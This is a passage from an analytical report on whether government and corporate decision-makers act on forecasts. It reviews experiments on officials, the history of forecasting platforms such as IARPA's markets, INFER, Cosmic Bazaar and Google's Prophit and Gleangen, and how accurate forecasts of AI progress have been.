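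Before a national conference of state treasury staff in May 2024, 143 officials forecast the results of an earlier pilot with 7,500 recipients. Accurate forecasters could win a $25 voucher. On average, the officials expected 5% of the 1,875 people offered no money to open an account, or about 94 people, but only one did. The researchers then showed the results to a random half of the officials and asked everyone to forecast the larger trial.

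Officials who had seen the pilot results significantly revised their forecasts. They also shifted some of a hypothetical $100,000 away from expanding the scheme or repeating the trial, and towards trials of other ideas. When asked whether such incentives work in general, they were more likely than the others to say no or that they were unsure. Officials' answers to this question depended most on whether their own organisation often used incentives. Briscese and List suggest that officials whose organisations did so may have known of other evidence, or may have found it uncomfortable to think that their programme did not work.

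The survey offers only weak evidence for the researchers' further conclusion that the bad news put officials off experiments in general. Officials who had seen it reported 60% interest in a meeting about joint research, against 67% among the others (p = 0.09), and 4% clicked on links to learn more about trials, against 11% (p = 0.06). Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis of the officials' survey. The officials who had seen the bad news also wanted to put more of the hypothetical money into new trials, which does not look like aversion. At most, a surprising result may make some officials less interested in hearing further results.

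They might have good reason, because when Briscese and List ran a similar survey with 1,200 members of the public, learning about the failed pilot lowered trust in the competence and integrity of the agency that ran it. A short explanation of why such results are useful restored only part of the lost trust. An official who commissions a forecast may face a similar risk, because an unwelcome answer can make the department's existing plans look foolish.

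### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Unlike trial results, which are measurements, forecasts are judgements. Critics of numerical forecasts have long argued that numbers make these judgements look more scientific than they are, which encourages officials to take risks on weak evidence. If so, it would be safer to express a forecast in vague words than as a percentage.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested this argument on 407 students at two American military colleges, most of them officers at about the rank of colonel. They read about possible operations, including a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a mission to support local forces. Half the students read the probabilities in words, such as "likely", and half as percentages. All of them then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported the operation and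 favoured waiting for more information.

Among 199 students at one college, who read only the hostage scenario, using numbers instead of words lowered average support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 208 students at the other, who read all three scenarios, numbers lowered support by only 0.10, which was not significant (p = 0.49). In a sample of 1,458 members of the public, support fell by 0.45.

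These results don't support the claim that numbers make officials reckless. The evidence that numbers make them cautious is narrower than the totals suggest, because all the firm evidence from officials comes from one story, the neutral version of a hostage rescue. Each scenario had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. Of the nine versions, the neutral hostage rescue was the only one that produced a significant change among the 208 officials, and the only one that the 199 officials read.

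The words and numbers in that story may also have described different missions. The researchers turned each phrase into a percentage by dividing the scale into seven equal bands. The table's last column shows how people usually understand the phrases, according to a survey of earlier studies that Friedman and colleagues used for another purpose.

| Estimate in the hostage scenario | Words | Number shown | Usual meaning of the words |
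|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, special forces can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| The enemy will wound or kill American soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid will wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

A reader who took the words in their usual sense would put the chance of rescuing the hostages at 59% (0.69 × 0.85) and the chance of harming civilians at 16%. In the numerical version, these chances were 52% and 35%. Officials who saw numbers were therefore probably judging a riskier operation, and some of their caution may have been a correct response to it. Those who saw words also had a diagram showing the seven phrases in order, which may have brought their reading closer to the numbers. The experiment can't show whether the extra caution came from the higher risk or from the numerical format,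 and the researchers say nobody yet knows whether it reflects better thinking about risk or a dislike of numbers.

If the phrases did mislead readers, as "a fair chance" misled Kennedy, that is a reason for forecasters to use numbers.

### When officials make the estimates

The same researchers found that when officials estimated probabilities themselves, they were less accurate with numbers than with phrases. The 208 officials answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, either in percentages or by choosing one of the seven phrases. To compare the two fairly, the researchers replaced each answer with the average percentage that other participants had in mind for the matching phrase. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores that were 14% worse. Their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 points from even odds instead of 19, and the extreme answers were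 too often wrong.

The gap came mainly from the weakest forecasters. Excluding the worst quarter of participants reduced the gap to 5%, and it was not significant among the better half. Other ways of converting phrases into percentages also reduced the gap, to as little as 6%.

Friedman later put similar questions to 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries at four military colleges in North America and Europe (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025). They made 63,130 judgements. Answering in numbers rather than words made no meaningful difference this time. This result deserves more weight than the earlier one because the test included nine times as many officials, and overconfidence from using numbers now looks like a minor problem.

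The officials were very overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. If all their answers had been less certain, 96% of the officials would have scored better. They did worse than the amateurs in the forecasting tournament that identified superforecasters. Events those amateurs rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

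A forecast is less likely to change an overconfident official's decision. Suppose two ministers will introduce a testing rule only if they think existing safeguards are more likely to fail than to hold. One is 90% sure that the safeguards will hold, and the other is 57% sure. Both receive a forecast that should cut the odds of the safeguards holding to a third, and both trust it completely and follow Bayes' rule. The first minister's odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, so that minister does not introduce the rule. The second minister's odds fall from about 1.3 to 1 to 0.44 to 1, or 31%, so that minister does. If 57% was the right starting point, the first minister made the wrong choice only because they were too confident before seeing the forecast.

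Officials may be less overconfident at work than in a survey. Most of Friedman's questions were about current facts, and he describes the answers as intuitions that people would normally check before acting. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made on the job. Overall, the analysts were not confident enough. But he points out that senior people often decide on intuition. For example, members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

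The bias also seems fairly easy to reduce. In an experiment within the survey, two minutes of training made officials significantly less overconfident. Such training is far cheaper than commissioning another forecast. However, the experiment measured how well officials answered survey questions, and better answers may not carry over to decisions months later.

### From trial results to AI forecasts

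These experiments suggest that officials can be open to evidence. Most of those who saw a trial result changed their estimates, some reallocated money, and a few changed policy. But AI forecasts differ from trial results in several ways, most of which would tend to reduce the effect.

The mayors learned what to send, to whom, and roughly how much money it would bring in. A forecast that AI systems will probably be able to do a certain kind of research by 2029 includes neither an action nor its payoff. Someone still has to work out which policies become better or worse if the forecast is true, and none of the experiments tested whether officials do that for themselves. A conditional forecast is closer to what the mayors received, but it is based on judgement, whereas the mayors' evidence came from trials.

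AI forecasts are also much more uncertain than the effect of a letter. In the experiments, wide confidence intervals led Vivalt and Coville's participants to move money from the programme to research, and numerical probabilities led some of the military students to prefer waiting. If officials treat AI forecasts similarly, an uncertain forecast will more often lead to another study than to a rule. This is sensible when the decision can wait and the study is likely to reduce the uncertainty, but questions about AI in the 2030s may not be answered until it is too late to act.

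The source probably also matters more for AI forecasts. Garcia-Hombrados and colleagues (2024), cited by Briscese and List, found that politicians respond more strongly to research from a source that shares their ideology. In Brazil the mayors' own association hosted the session, and nobody had an obvious reason to exaggerate how well a tax letter works. Many AI forecasts come from companies that sell AI or from groups that campaign about its dangers. Officials who discount forecasts for that reason are often right to do so, and the experiments do not show how to overcome this distrust.

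Forecasts could do as well as trials at showing officials that their own predictions were wrong. The treasury officials changed their minds after they made a prediction and learned within minutes that it was far too high. Short-range questions about AI can give officials the same experience, though more slowly. An official who writes down what AI systems will be able to do by next summer, and turns out to be badly wrong, has a reason to reconsider their longer-range assumptions. Forecasts for 2040 cannot be checked soon enough to prompt this.

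### The missing trial

These conclusions are inferences from related evidence. In 2026, during an online debate about funding for forecasting, Eva Vivalt wrote that she knew of no randomised trial of the impact of forecasts other than one she was running.

Such a trial could copy the Brazilian design. Researchers would invite a random half of a group of officials to a briefing on AI forecasts, and check a year or two later what the officials' departments had done. They would also need a third group, which the Brazilian study lacked, that attended a briefing on the same subject without any probabilities. This would separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of drawing officials' attention to the subject.

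The main obstacle is the small number of decision-makers. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Brazil, at the usual significance level and from the same 32% baseline, would need about 700 municipalities or departments across two groups if everyone invited came. It would need about 4,600 if only 38% came. Hjort and colleagues had usable answers from about 1,465 municipalities, which helps to explain why their confidence interval reaches zero. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities that all face the same decision about tax letters, but only a few governments and companies make the most important decisions about advanced AI, and no two face quite the same choice.

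Researchers could settle for measuring beliefs, which takes far fewer people. Briscese and List detected a clear change in forecasts with a sample of 123 officials. Or researchers could randomise decisions instead of decision-makers, for example by attaching forecasts to half the grant applications a funder considers in a year. A single institution can provide hundreds of such decisions. But staff who learn something from the forecasts on one application may use it when judging the next, which would make decisions on the two halves more alike and the forecasts look less useful than they were.

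## The record of forecasting platforms inside governments and companies

Governments and companies have run forecasting platforms, many of them for their own staff, for about twenty years. This record is longer than that of the experiments on officials, but it lacks their controlled conditions. Most of the best-known platforms have closed, including some whose forecasts were accurate.

### The Policy Analysis Market

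After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies needed better ways to share information. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, responded with a prediction market on world politics, the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would have predicted figures such as US military casualties and world trade. They would also have predicted combinations of events, which would have given officials forecasts conditional on their own policies. For example, traders could have predicted how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, and how that would affect oil prices.

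The Pentagon's planned online market in terrorism futures never opened. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it at a press conference on a Monday in 2003, four days before testing was due to begin, according to Internet News' *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*. The next morning Senator John Warner announced that the Pentagon had agreed to drop it. Lawmakers worried that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). Critics objected to the whole idea of betting on violence, and the market had no accuracy record for them to dispute.

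### The ACE tournament and the classified market

In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the US intelligence agencies, started two forecasting projects. One was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), a tournament between teams of researchers that ran until 2015. The Los Angeles Times described it as a four-year, $50 million programme. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It recruited members of the public, trained them, and put them in teams. It asked them for probabilities directly instead of having them trade, and gave extra weight to the superforecasters.

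The other project was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the agencies' classified network. Government staff traded points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. These figures come from a January 2018 presentation, so the final totals may be higher.

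Samotin and colleagues report that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The psychologist David Mandel disputed the study they rely on, arguing in a 2019 commentary that it was too soon to tell. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were members of the public, but they reportedly beat the classified market, which was made up of government staff who could read secret intelligence, by 25–30%. That figure appears in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. It comes from a talk by Tetlock, who had an obvious interest in the result.

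These forecasts rarely appeared in the reports that policymakers read. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the projects. One estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times. That is about one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to use forecasts from polls like the tournament's in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material to analysts.

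One person's estimate could easily be wrong, and analysts could have checked a market price before writing without citing it. The same interviewee said the market's output was hard to cite in the form that finished reports require. But even if the true figure were several times higher, the market would have made very little difference to formal reporting.

The two projects ended for different reasons. ACE was a research programme with a limited term, so its end in 2015 does not indicate failure. IARPA claims that it "launched an entire industry of Superforecasting", and the winning team's work did lead to a consulting firm, Good Judgment Inc. The market was a working service that needed a permanent owner, but IARPA develops tools and passes them to the intelligence agencies to operate. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, took over the market but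 later handed it back. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a mature system was outside their remit, and the funding expired in 2020.

### Perry World House's three reasons

Ciocca and colleagues give three reasons why American programmes of this kind stalled or died out:

- **No clear user.** Some programmes advanced the science of forecasting without deciding who would use the results, and put too little effort into communicating with those people.
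- **No visible product.** Policymakers can see what a stealth aircraft does, but find it harder to see the effects of a better probability.
- **No money for the transition.** Research agencies stop paying once they have shown that a technology works, while the offices that might adopt it want something more mature. Pentagon insiders call this gap "the valley of death".

The funding gap fits the classified market almost exactly, and the lack of a clear user fits ACE. The idea that forecasts failed because they are intangible is less convincing, since a British platform attracted users from across government with the same kind of product. None of the three reasons explains the end of the Policy Analysis Market, which politicians stopped before anyone could try it.

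Ciocca and colleagues were arguing for a new American platform, and Open Philanthropy, which also funds forecasting, paid for their paper. They blamed the way earlier programmes were administered and did not question the value of the forecasts, which suits their argument. The forecasts may also have answered questions that policymakers did not need answered, as many of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed suggested.

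### INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

In September 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting platform. Its first part, a public website called INFER, opened in February 2022. INFER grew out of Foretell, a platform at Georgetown University. A University of Maryland laboratory ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs, and Open Philanthropy provided seed funding. The first questions covered AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change.

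Ciocca and colleagues expected two further sites for government staff to open later in 2022. INFER moved to RAND, a large American policy research institute, in February 2024. In announcing the move, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still mentioned only the public site and a goal of expanding to classified ones. It is unclear whether the Council ever built a classified site of its own.

INFER's intended users were American decision-makers in general. It produced regular regional reports and issued alerts when forecasts moved sharply, including one on Chinese chip production in November 2022. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists the dates and subjects of these reports but doesn't show what anyone did in response.

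At RAND, the platform had more clearly identified users. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes work for a team studying whether China could make its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The team was comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts, and one member, Ying Yi Dang, said the results would help inform proposals for American AI strategy. An unnamed US government office asked about China's AI technology, as well as conflicts and economic crises elsewhere. These forecasts reached people who advise decision-makers, but the overview does not report any decision that changed because of them.

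It does report that 50 selected forecasters consistently beat the rest of the crowd in 2024, which suggests that RAND could identify good forecasters. The lithography team was trying to find out whether the crowd knew anything that RAND's own experts did not, and this result does not show whether it did.

In May 2025 RAND (2025) still aimed to make its Forecasting Initiative the world's leading crowd-forecasting operation on policy questions. The platform closed in 2026, after the forecasters' last questions in the summer, one of which was resolved on 27 July (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will the global average temperature anomaly for June 2026 be*, 2026). The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive lists 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people on 409 questions, and preserves the accuracy rankings and outcomes. It records that the programme has ended, but not why.

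### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies answered 30 to 40 live questions, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, using only public information. The site ranked them by accuracy. In its first year, 1,300 people in 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 of them forecast regularly each month.

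The platform had collected 19,000 forecasts by November 2021 and had grown to 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, according to INFER (2023). By then the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office responsible for standards of analysis across the British intelligence agencies, was running it. That year the office and INFER agreed to put identical questions to their two groups of forecasters, on subjects including AI, and to compare the results. Differences between the groups could have shown analysts where to look more closely, but the announcement did not mention any decision that the answers would inform.

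Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States because many people took part, from many parts of government. They give no figures for its accuracy or its use in intelligence reports. The American classified market also did well on participation, with more than three times as many forecasters as Cosmic Bazaar had in its first year.

In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) invited companies to express interest in supplying crowd-forecasting software for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice does not mention Cosmic Bazaar or commit the government to buying anything. It shows that part of the British government still wanted crowd forecasts four years after Cosmic Bazaar began, but it is unclear whether a purchase followed or whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running.

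### Google's internal markets

Google has run two prediction markets for its staff. Dan Schwarz, who founded the second, tells their history in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. The first, Prophit, opened in April 2005, and about 20% of employees placed bets over the next three years. It covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives, such as the number of Gmail users by a certain date, although a third of the markets were just for fun. The best forecasters shared $10,000 in prizes each quarter.

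A 2009 paper by Bo Cowgill, one of Prophit's creators, examined the market's first two and a half years. Its probabilities were fairly close to how often events happened, and they got closer over time. Employees were somewhat too optimistic about Google, and those who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar bets. Schwarz later found both patterns in his own market.

One of the few stories of a forecast leading to a particular action also comes from Prophit. Google had listed filling a senior post among its objectives for six quarters. Prophit gave a very low probability that the company would make the hire on time. One executive joked at a company meeting about the staff's "lack of brown-nosing". The executives then "made some hard decisions" and made the hire by the deadline.

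This looks like instrumental use, and the six quarters give a rough idea of what might have happened without the forecast. But the evidence is an anecdote that Cowgill told Schwarz years later, and the executives may simply have lost patience with the delay.

If the company made the hire because of the forecast, it also made the forecast wrong. If the market had put the chance of a hire at 10%, for example, the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.81, which is very poor. An organisation that judged its forecasters only on accuracy would therefore count one of Prophit's most useful forecasts among its worst.

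Prophit closed because its creators had designed it as a product for the public. American gambling law was an obstacle, so Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly asked the futures regulator to legalise prediction markets. By the time Google's team went to Washington in March 2010, the financial crisis had ended political support for deregulation. Google stopped providing engineers and money for lobbying, a version inside a Chinese social network failed, and the last bets paid out in 2011. Cowgill later regretted that the team had treated the internal market as a step towards a public product rather than as a product in its own right.

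With that regret in mind, Schwarz tried to build a market that would influence decisions. He started at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, where engineers disagreed about which projects would most improve safety. He built a prototype market to combine their predictions, but no manager backed it. One vice-president said it would help divisions share safety information, but that his own division was trying to restrict that information.

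Schwarz returned to Google and launched Gleangen in April 2020, just after the pandemic had sent employees home. Early markets on office reopenings and vaccines drew thousands of people, and several times gave a high probability to a company policy long before management adopted it. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees had placed a bet. Schwarz found it much harder to interest managers. He offered to improve the forecasts that Google used to buy computers, power and land for its data centres, where an error could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that Gleangen would be more accurate, but they needed forecasts that hundreds of people could inspect, adjust and take responsibility for, which they could not do with a market price.

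In 2022 Schwarz and the heads of Google's main language-model teams wrote questions for Gleangen's contest on AI. They asked about Google's own progress, such as whether it would add a language model to Gmail by spring 2023. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's executives much more than it surprised the people building the models, who had written the questions. Schwarz concluded that the executives would have wanted forecasts about competitors, such as whether Microsoft would add a language model to Outlook.

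Soon after the contest began, Google gave Gleangen permanent staff in its behavioural economics team. It was still running in August 2024.

### What went with survival

The table compares the seven platforms. "Owner" means the organisation that ran the platform or paid for it.

| Platform | Evidence of accuracy | Intended user | Owner | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | None | US officials | DARPA | Cancelled in 2003 before opening |
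| ACE | Winner beat the classified market by a reported 25–30% | Intelligence analysts | IARPA | Research programme ended in 2015 |
| Classified market | Beat intelligence reports in one disputed study | Intelligence analysts | IARPA, briefly the National Intelligence Council | Funding expired in 2020 |
| INFER and its RAND successor | Selected forecasters beat the crowd | US officials, later RAND teams | A university laboratory, then RAND | Closed in 2026 |
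| Cosmic Bazaar | No published figures | British intelligence analysts | Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment | Running in 2023, later unclear |
| Prophit | Well calibrated, slightly optimistic | Google staff, later the public | Volunteers at Google | Closed in 2011 |
| Gleangen | Slightly optimistic, like Prophit | Google managers | Google's behavioural economics team | Running in August 2024 |

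Accuracy does not explain which platforms lasted. Prophit closed despite good accuracy results, while Cosmic Bazaar grew without publishing any. Google's data-centre managers turned down a forecast they expected to be better than their own.

Having a named user did not guarantee a platform's survival either. Research teams submitted questions to RAND's platform, but it still closed within about two years. A senior supporter may help, and the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought one was essential, but public support from senior leaders was not enough. Prophit's creators presented their results on stage beside Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and a deputy director of national intelligence announced INFER. In both cases, the support did not last as long as the platform needed funding.

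A permanent office that treats forecasting as part of its job seems to matter more. Cosmic Bazaar and Gleangen both had one, as does the Political Instability Task Force, an older American programme that the CIA set up in 1994 and that was still running in 2022. The task force mostly uses statistical data to predict which countries will become unstable, so it does not depend on busy officials volunteering forecasts. The classified market had no such office after the National Intelligence Council handed it back.

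This pattern is weak and rests on a handful of cases. Cosmic Bazaar and Gleangen are among the newest platforms, and neither has a public record as long as the classified market's ten years. An office may also adopt a platform because it is already popular, in which case ownership is partly a result of success. Gleangen had thousands of users before it had any official staff.

Survival is also a poor measure of a platform's influence. The clearest case of a forecast changing a decision comes from Prophit, which closed, and a platform can last because staff enjoy it or because it trains analysts, without affecting any decision. Programme records seldom show whether forecasts changed decisions, because they cover forecasts, forecasters and accuracy scores but rarely the decisions themselves. RAND's archive, for example, records how the crowd's probability moved on every scored question, but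 not what any official intended to do before and after seeing the forecast. The closures are good evidence that the platforms lacked lasting support, but much weaker evidence that their forecasts had no effect.

### Late 2026

The RAND Forecasting Initiative continues without its own crowd of forecasters. RAND now advises research teams and outside clients on how to use forecasts, including those from commercial platforms, and trains them in forecasting methods. Clients start with a strategic question, such as how NATO should position its forces in Poland, and RAND's staff break it down into questions that forecasters can answer. This gives every question a user from the start, which INFER's public website did not. RAND also continues to write for intelligence analysts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May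 2026) argues for fitting forecasting to the structured techniques that analysts already use.

RAND's forecasting platform hosted questions about AI until it closed. One was whether a state-backed, AI-enabled cyberattack would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's page *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) records 327 forecasts from 67 people. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and RAND judged that no such attack had happened, which gives that forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.0016. The page does not name anyone who had asked for the forecast, though many governments could have used it.

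As of late 2026, none of the government platforms described here is publicly known to be collecting AI forecasts for a named decision-maker. The people Perry World House interviewed gave, on average, a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years, a period that ends in 2027 at the earliest.

Companies may be further ahead, but little about their platforms is public. Anthropic has had an internal prediction market since at least the summer of 2024. Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it at a forecasting conference that summer and said it had a "focus on decision-makers".

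## First-hand accounts of why forecasts go unused

Most explanations of why officials ignore forecasts come from people who tried to supply the forecasts, and a few come from people who might have used them. They complain mainly about trust, timing, and questions that do not fit the decision.

### Trust

One common explanation for why so few institutions use forecasts, according to an adviser whom decision-makers pay to think about the future, is that a good track record doesn't show whether a particular forecast will be right. Even if events that a forecaster rated 80% likely have happened 80% of the time, a minister facing a single decision cannot tell whether this forecast will be wrong. This argument is weak, because a reliable 80% is the right probability to act on even if the choice comes only once. A better reason for doubt is that superforecasters earned the title mostly on short-range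 questions about world politics, and their skill may not carry over to decisions about AI rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives a partial answer to why forecasts go unused. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity, and it later scored them on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress.

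The Forecasting Research Institute has since found the same error in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers forecasts made in late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecasts were still much too low, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an even higher best score of 53% at the end of 2025.

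In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon of AI systems, which the research organisation METR tracks. This is the length of software task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result close to the panel's end-of-year forecasts before the survey closed.

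The best contrary evidence is a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the forecasts, which were close to the actual outcomes on several benchmarks.

| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
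| LEAP experts | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| LEAP superforecasters | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
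| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected such machines later than 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, which suggests that the group did not do well only because it expected fast progress in general. The respondents' worst misses were on matters close to policy. For example, OpenAI raised from medium to high its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The median respondent had given this only a 30% chance.

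Officials can't easily tell which group to believe. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, scored a range of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. But in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters on the panel expected faster progress than the experts did. They expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030.

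If forecasters keep making the same error, readers can correct for it. An official who assumed that AI would advance faster than the median forecast would have done well in these surveys, while one who ignored the forecasters and relied on ordinary opinion would probably have done worse. But forecasters also correct themselves. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the panel raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale. An official who adjusts forecasts like these even further could overcorrect.

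Forecasts also often come without reasons. Perry World House interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts, including people from the defence and state departments and the intelligence agencies. One told Ciocca and colleagues that they would want to know the evidence behind a forecast, including any reasons the probability wasn't higher. Another would ask who the forecasters were, why the organisers had selected them, and who had written the question. Michael Story, a forecaster, recalls Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, saying that some of the most useful material he received on the pandemic explained what was going on and so helped people see their options, rather than giving forecasts.

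Some forecasters do give reasons, including the LEAP panel's members, whose explanations the Forecasting Research Institute analyses in published work. The institute found that people who gave similar numbers often had very different reasons. For example, some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. A reader who saw only the median would miss these differences, but many officials do not have time to read the explanations.

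The last source of distrust is that keeping score can embarrass senior people whose authority rests on their judgement. *Predicting the Future* (Pignataro, 2026) reports a conference talk in which Laura Gilbert, formerly of the data science team at 10 Downing Street, described policy experts dismissing her models. She concluded that experts often rely on personal confidence instead of accuracy. This is only her account, and the experts may have had sound objections to the models. Many British officials accepted rankings on Cosmic Bazaar, where forecasters were anonymous, so the risk of embarrassment seems manageable for people who forecast under a pseudonym. The risk may be greater for a senior official when an outside forecast contradicts their published advice.

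### Questions that do not fit

James Newport was a senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, where he led the team handling its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. He now directs the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting workshops and projects for government teams and AI organisations. He says senior officials often do not know which risks they should be looking at, so they are not ready for a precise answer to a well-defined question. He also says forecasters spend weeks on a question's exact wording and far less time finding out what the organisation is struggling with. People building AI forecasting tools, including some in government, have told him that once their tools worked fairly well, they found users wanted help choosing questions more than they wanted probabilities.

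Officials need this help only with some questions. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, has asked departments to send it questions to forecast. Its examples include when an essential IT upgrade will work, how many people will sign up to a flagship scheme, and how many staff will leave an overstretched team in the next six months. A manager already knows why these matter. Newport's argument applies better to subjects like advanced AI, where officials may not agree on what the problem is, let alone which event to forecast.

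The British government already has methods for finding such questions. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* describes how the Government Office for Science works with departments to turn emerging trends into scenarios. They use the scenarios to look for new risks and opportunities and to test whether current policies are robust, not to predict the future. This supports Newport's view of what officials want, but it shows only what the exercises are for, not whether they change policy. Forecasters could build on this work by estimating how likely the developments in each scenario are.

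Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the problem as a forecaster some years before Newport did. He had competed on Metaculus and on Foretell, the platform that became INFER. His main example was a tournament on AI progress run by Open Philanthropy and Metaculus, one of the best-funded efforts he knew of. Each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters. In one round most questions had few comments or none, and when the organisers started requiring three comments, forecasters generally wrote very brief ones. Much of the work was extending a trend and putting a range around it, and Lifland guessed that the results would not affect anyone's decisions.

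Lifland blamed Metaculus's incentives, which rewarded people for spending a little time on many questions. He therefore spent several months forecasting every question due to resolve within a year and a half instead of studying a few important ones in depth. He also noticed that when he explained his forecasts, other forecasters moved towards his number, which gave him an incentive to keep his reasoning to himself. If other competitors reacted the same way, the contest discouraged them from giving the reasons that Perry World House's interviewees wanted.

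Lifland doubted that forecasts go unused mainly because people are unwilling to use them, at least in effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI safety. He had seen organisations in the movement show interest in forecasts but receive nothing useful, though he acknowledged that many reasonable people disagreed with him. Newport, by contrast, had seen the movement's organisations ignore structured forecasting in their own decisions and grantmaking, and he doubted that many people who enjoy reading forecasts change their plans because of them. One reader replied with a counterexample, an animal welfare fund that forecasts the outcomes of its grants.

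Both men could be right, because Lifland saw interest in forecasts while Newport looked for changed decisions. An organisation can easily ask for a forecast, but acting on it may mean dropping a plan that staff have worked on for months. If better questions were all that was missing, forecasts written for a particular user should have had more visible effects. RAND's work for its own research teams gives Newport some support, since no changed decision was reported in 2024, although such decisions may have stayed private.

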